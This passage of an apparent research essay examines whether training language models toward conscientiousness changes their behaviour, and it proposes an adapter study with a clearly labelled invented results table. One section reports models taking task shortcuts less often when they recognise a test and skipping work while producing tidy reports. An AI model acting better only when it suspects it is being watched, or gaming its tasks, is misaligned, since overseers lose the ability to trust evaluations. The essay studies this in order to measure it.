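Evidence also suggests that models differ in stable ways that a general lean can't explain. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair, 2026) analyzed 74.9 million ratings that ten models gave to over 100,000 words on 14 scales. A pattern unique to each model remained after the analysis removed what the models agreed on, each model's general lean, and random noise. A model's pattern on 13 scales helped predict its pattern on the remaining one. Rating words is very different from doing a job, so this is only indirect support for lasting behavioral traits.

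Even if models organize their behavior differently from people, a developer who advertises a "conscientious" agent invites users to expect everything the word implies in a person. If the agent checks its work but ignores rules, the training had an effect, but the label is misleading.

### Conditions that models lack

Some human correlations may depend on conditions that models don't share. Conscientiousness matters most late in a long shift, when people are tired and tempted to skip steps. If nobody got tired, careful and careless workers might perform equally well. Neurotic people may talk more because they turn to friends for support, and agreeable people have friendships to protect. A chatbot that talks to each user only once has no such relationships, and it loses nothing by being generous in a story. So a mismatch may mean only that the model lacks the conditions that cause the behavior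 in people.

Describing the missing condition in the prompt is a poor substitute. Lin discusses an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model was at first more likely to buy a product as its price rose, apparently because it treated a higher price as a sign that competitors' prices had changed too. In the same way, a model given the prompt "you have been working for nine hours" may write like a tired character, and the test would then measure the model's concept of tiredness.

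Some of these conditions do have rough counterparts in language models. According to Lin, models become less stable as a conversation grows because recent text can outweigh earlier text, so a rule given at the start may be harder to follow at item 300 than at item 3. Extra checks can use up an agent's limited steps, and a memory file can give an agent a lasting relationship with a colleague. Researchers can check whether such a condition matters by testing the original model first. If it breaks the rule more often late in the job, the job's length is affecting it somewhat as fatigue affects people.

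Lin recommends developing such counterparts, or "computational analogs", for psychological traits, and suggests well-structured responses and consistent formatting for conscientiousness. These seem too weak as evidence of the trait, because a model can skip half the work and still produce a well-formatted report.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better because it suspects that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card (the developer's report on its tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema points out that the system card contains little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

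A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. When an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them tentative.

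Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 differed by 23 percentage points without the added line announcing the test and by 46 with it. If Fable 5.2 had been a version of Fable 5.1 trained to be conscientious, adding that line would have doubled the apparent effect of the training.

People in laboratories also know they are being studied, and psychologists still learn from their behavior. Being watched may make everyone behave better, which would make differences between people harder to see. Comparing a trained model with a control avoids this problem only if both recognize the test equally often and react the same way. The Fable results suggest that even closely related models can react very differently.

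Researchers can run each task with and without an announcement that it is a test, then compare the results. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may suspect a test even without the announcement and may not mention its suspicion. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, an earlier model, did not always express its awareness of being tested. Logs of ordinary work are a useful further check.

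### A stronger test for conscientiousness

A better test would compare many separately trained adapters on unfamiliar tasks, with predictions fixed in advance. For example, a researcher could train ten adapters toward high conscientiousness, ten toward low conscientiousness and ten as controls. Each adapter would have its own random seed and sample of training dialogues, and would count as one case however many times it ran. The researcher would remove dialogues about data entry, checking work or admitting mistakes from the training data, because the test measures these behaviors.

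The adapters would then do three jobs:

- The model sorts complaints as in the earlier rule-following test, with visible subject lines and 300 complaints instead of 40.
- The model matches invoices to payments, with no instruction to check the results. The log shows how many entries it reopened.
- The model completes a list of steps, one of which is impossible, and writes a note for the next worker. The researcher counts the notes that admit the missing step.

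A group of people would do short versions of the same jobs and fill in a questionnaire, to confirm that the behaviors correlate with conscientiousness in people. The researcher would also adjust the jobs until the original model showed each behavior about half the time.

Before testing the adapters, the researcher would publish the predictions. The high adapters should score above the controls on all three jobs and the low adapters below them, and the difference should grow as the adapter's scale rises from 0.5 to 1 and 1.5. The researcher should also specify which results would count as failure. Model data are so easy to collect that, without such a plan, a researcher could try dozens of prompts and report only the one that worked. Lin says preregistration is still rare in this field, though Contreras preregistered and listed every later change to the plan.

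Testing both ends of the trait makes failures easier to interpret. If the low adapters behave worse but the high ones don't improve, the original model may have had little room to improve. If neither group changes its behavior but a judge can tell their writing apart, the training probably changed only their style. If both groups get worse, general damage is more likely.

Any questionnaire should be in a separate conversation, so that the model can't copy its own answers, and no prompt should name the trait.

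The researcher would also measure one behavior for each of the other four traits, such as unrequested messages for extraversion. To check the adapters' general ability, the researcher would have them solve arithmetic problems and sort complaints without visible subject lines. In tasks with labeled options, the researcher should swap the labels, because Meyer and colleagues found that models can choose one label more often regardless of what it stands for.

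The table shows invented results at an adapter scale of 1.

| Measure (invented data) | Original model | Low adapters | Control adapters | High adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints opened as the rule requires | 58% | 51% | 65% | 78% |
| Complaints opened after a test announcement | 71% | 66% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints sorted correctly with no shortcut | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Notes that admit the impossible step | 47% | 38% | 50% | 66% |
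| Conversations with an unrequested message | 6% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

The share of complaints opened is 13 percentage points higher for the high adapters than for the controls. If adapters in the same group have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of this difference is 8 × √(2/10), or 3.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the high adapters only with the original model would have given a difference of 20 points, but seven of those points come from the training procedure itself. The difference is still 11 points when the prompt announces a test, and skill and sociability hardly change. These results would be good evidence that the training made the model more careful, not just more talkative or more skilled.

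Ten adapters per group are enough only because the invented effect is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(.20)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 194$$

independent cases. Two equal groups whose averages differ by .4 standard deviations have a correlation of about .20 between group and behavior, so the researcher would need about 97 high adapters and 97 controls. This is feasible for a small model, since one project has already trained 134 adapters on a model with 4 billion parameters. With a much larger model, a developer could probably afford only a few adapters, and would reliably detect only effects much larger than those typical in people.
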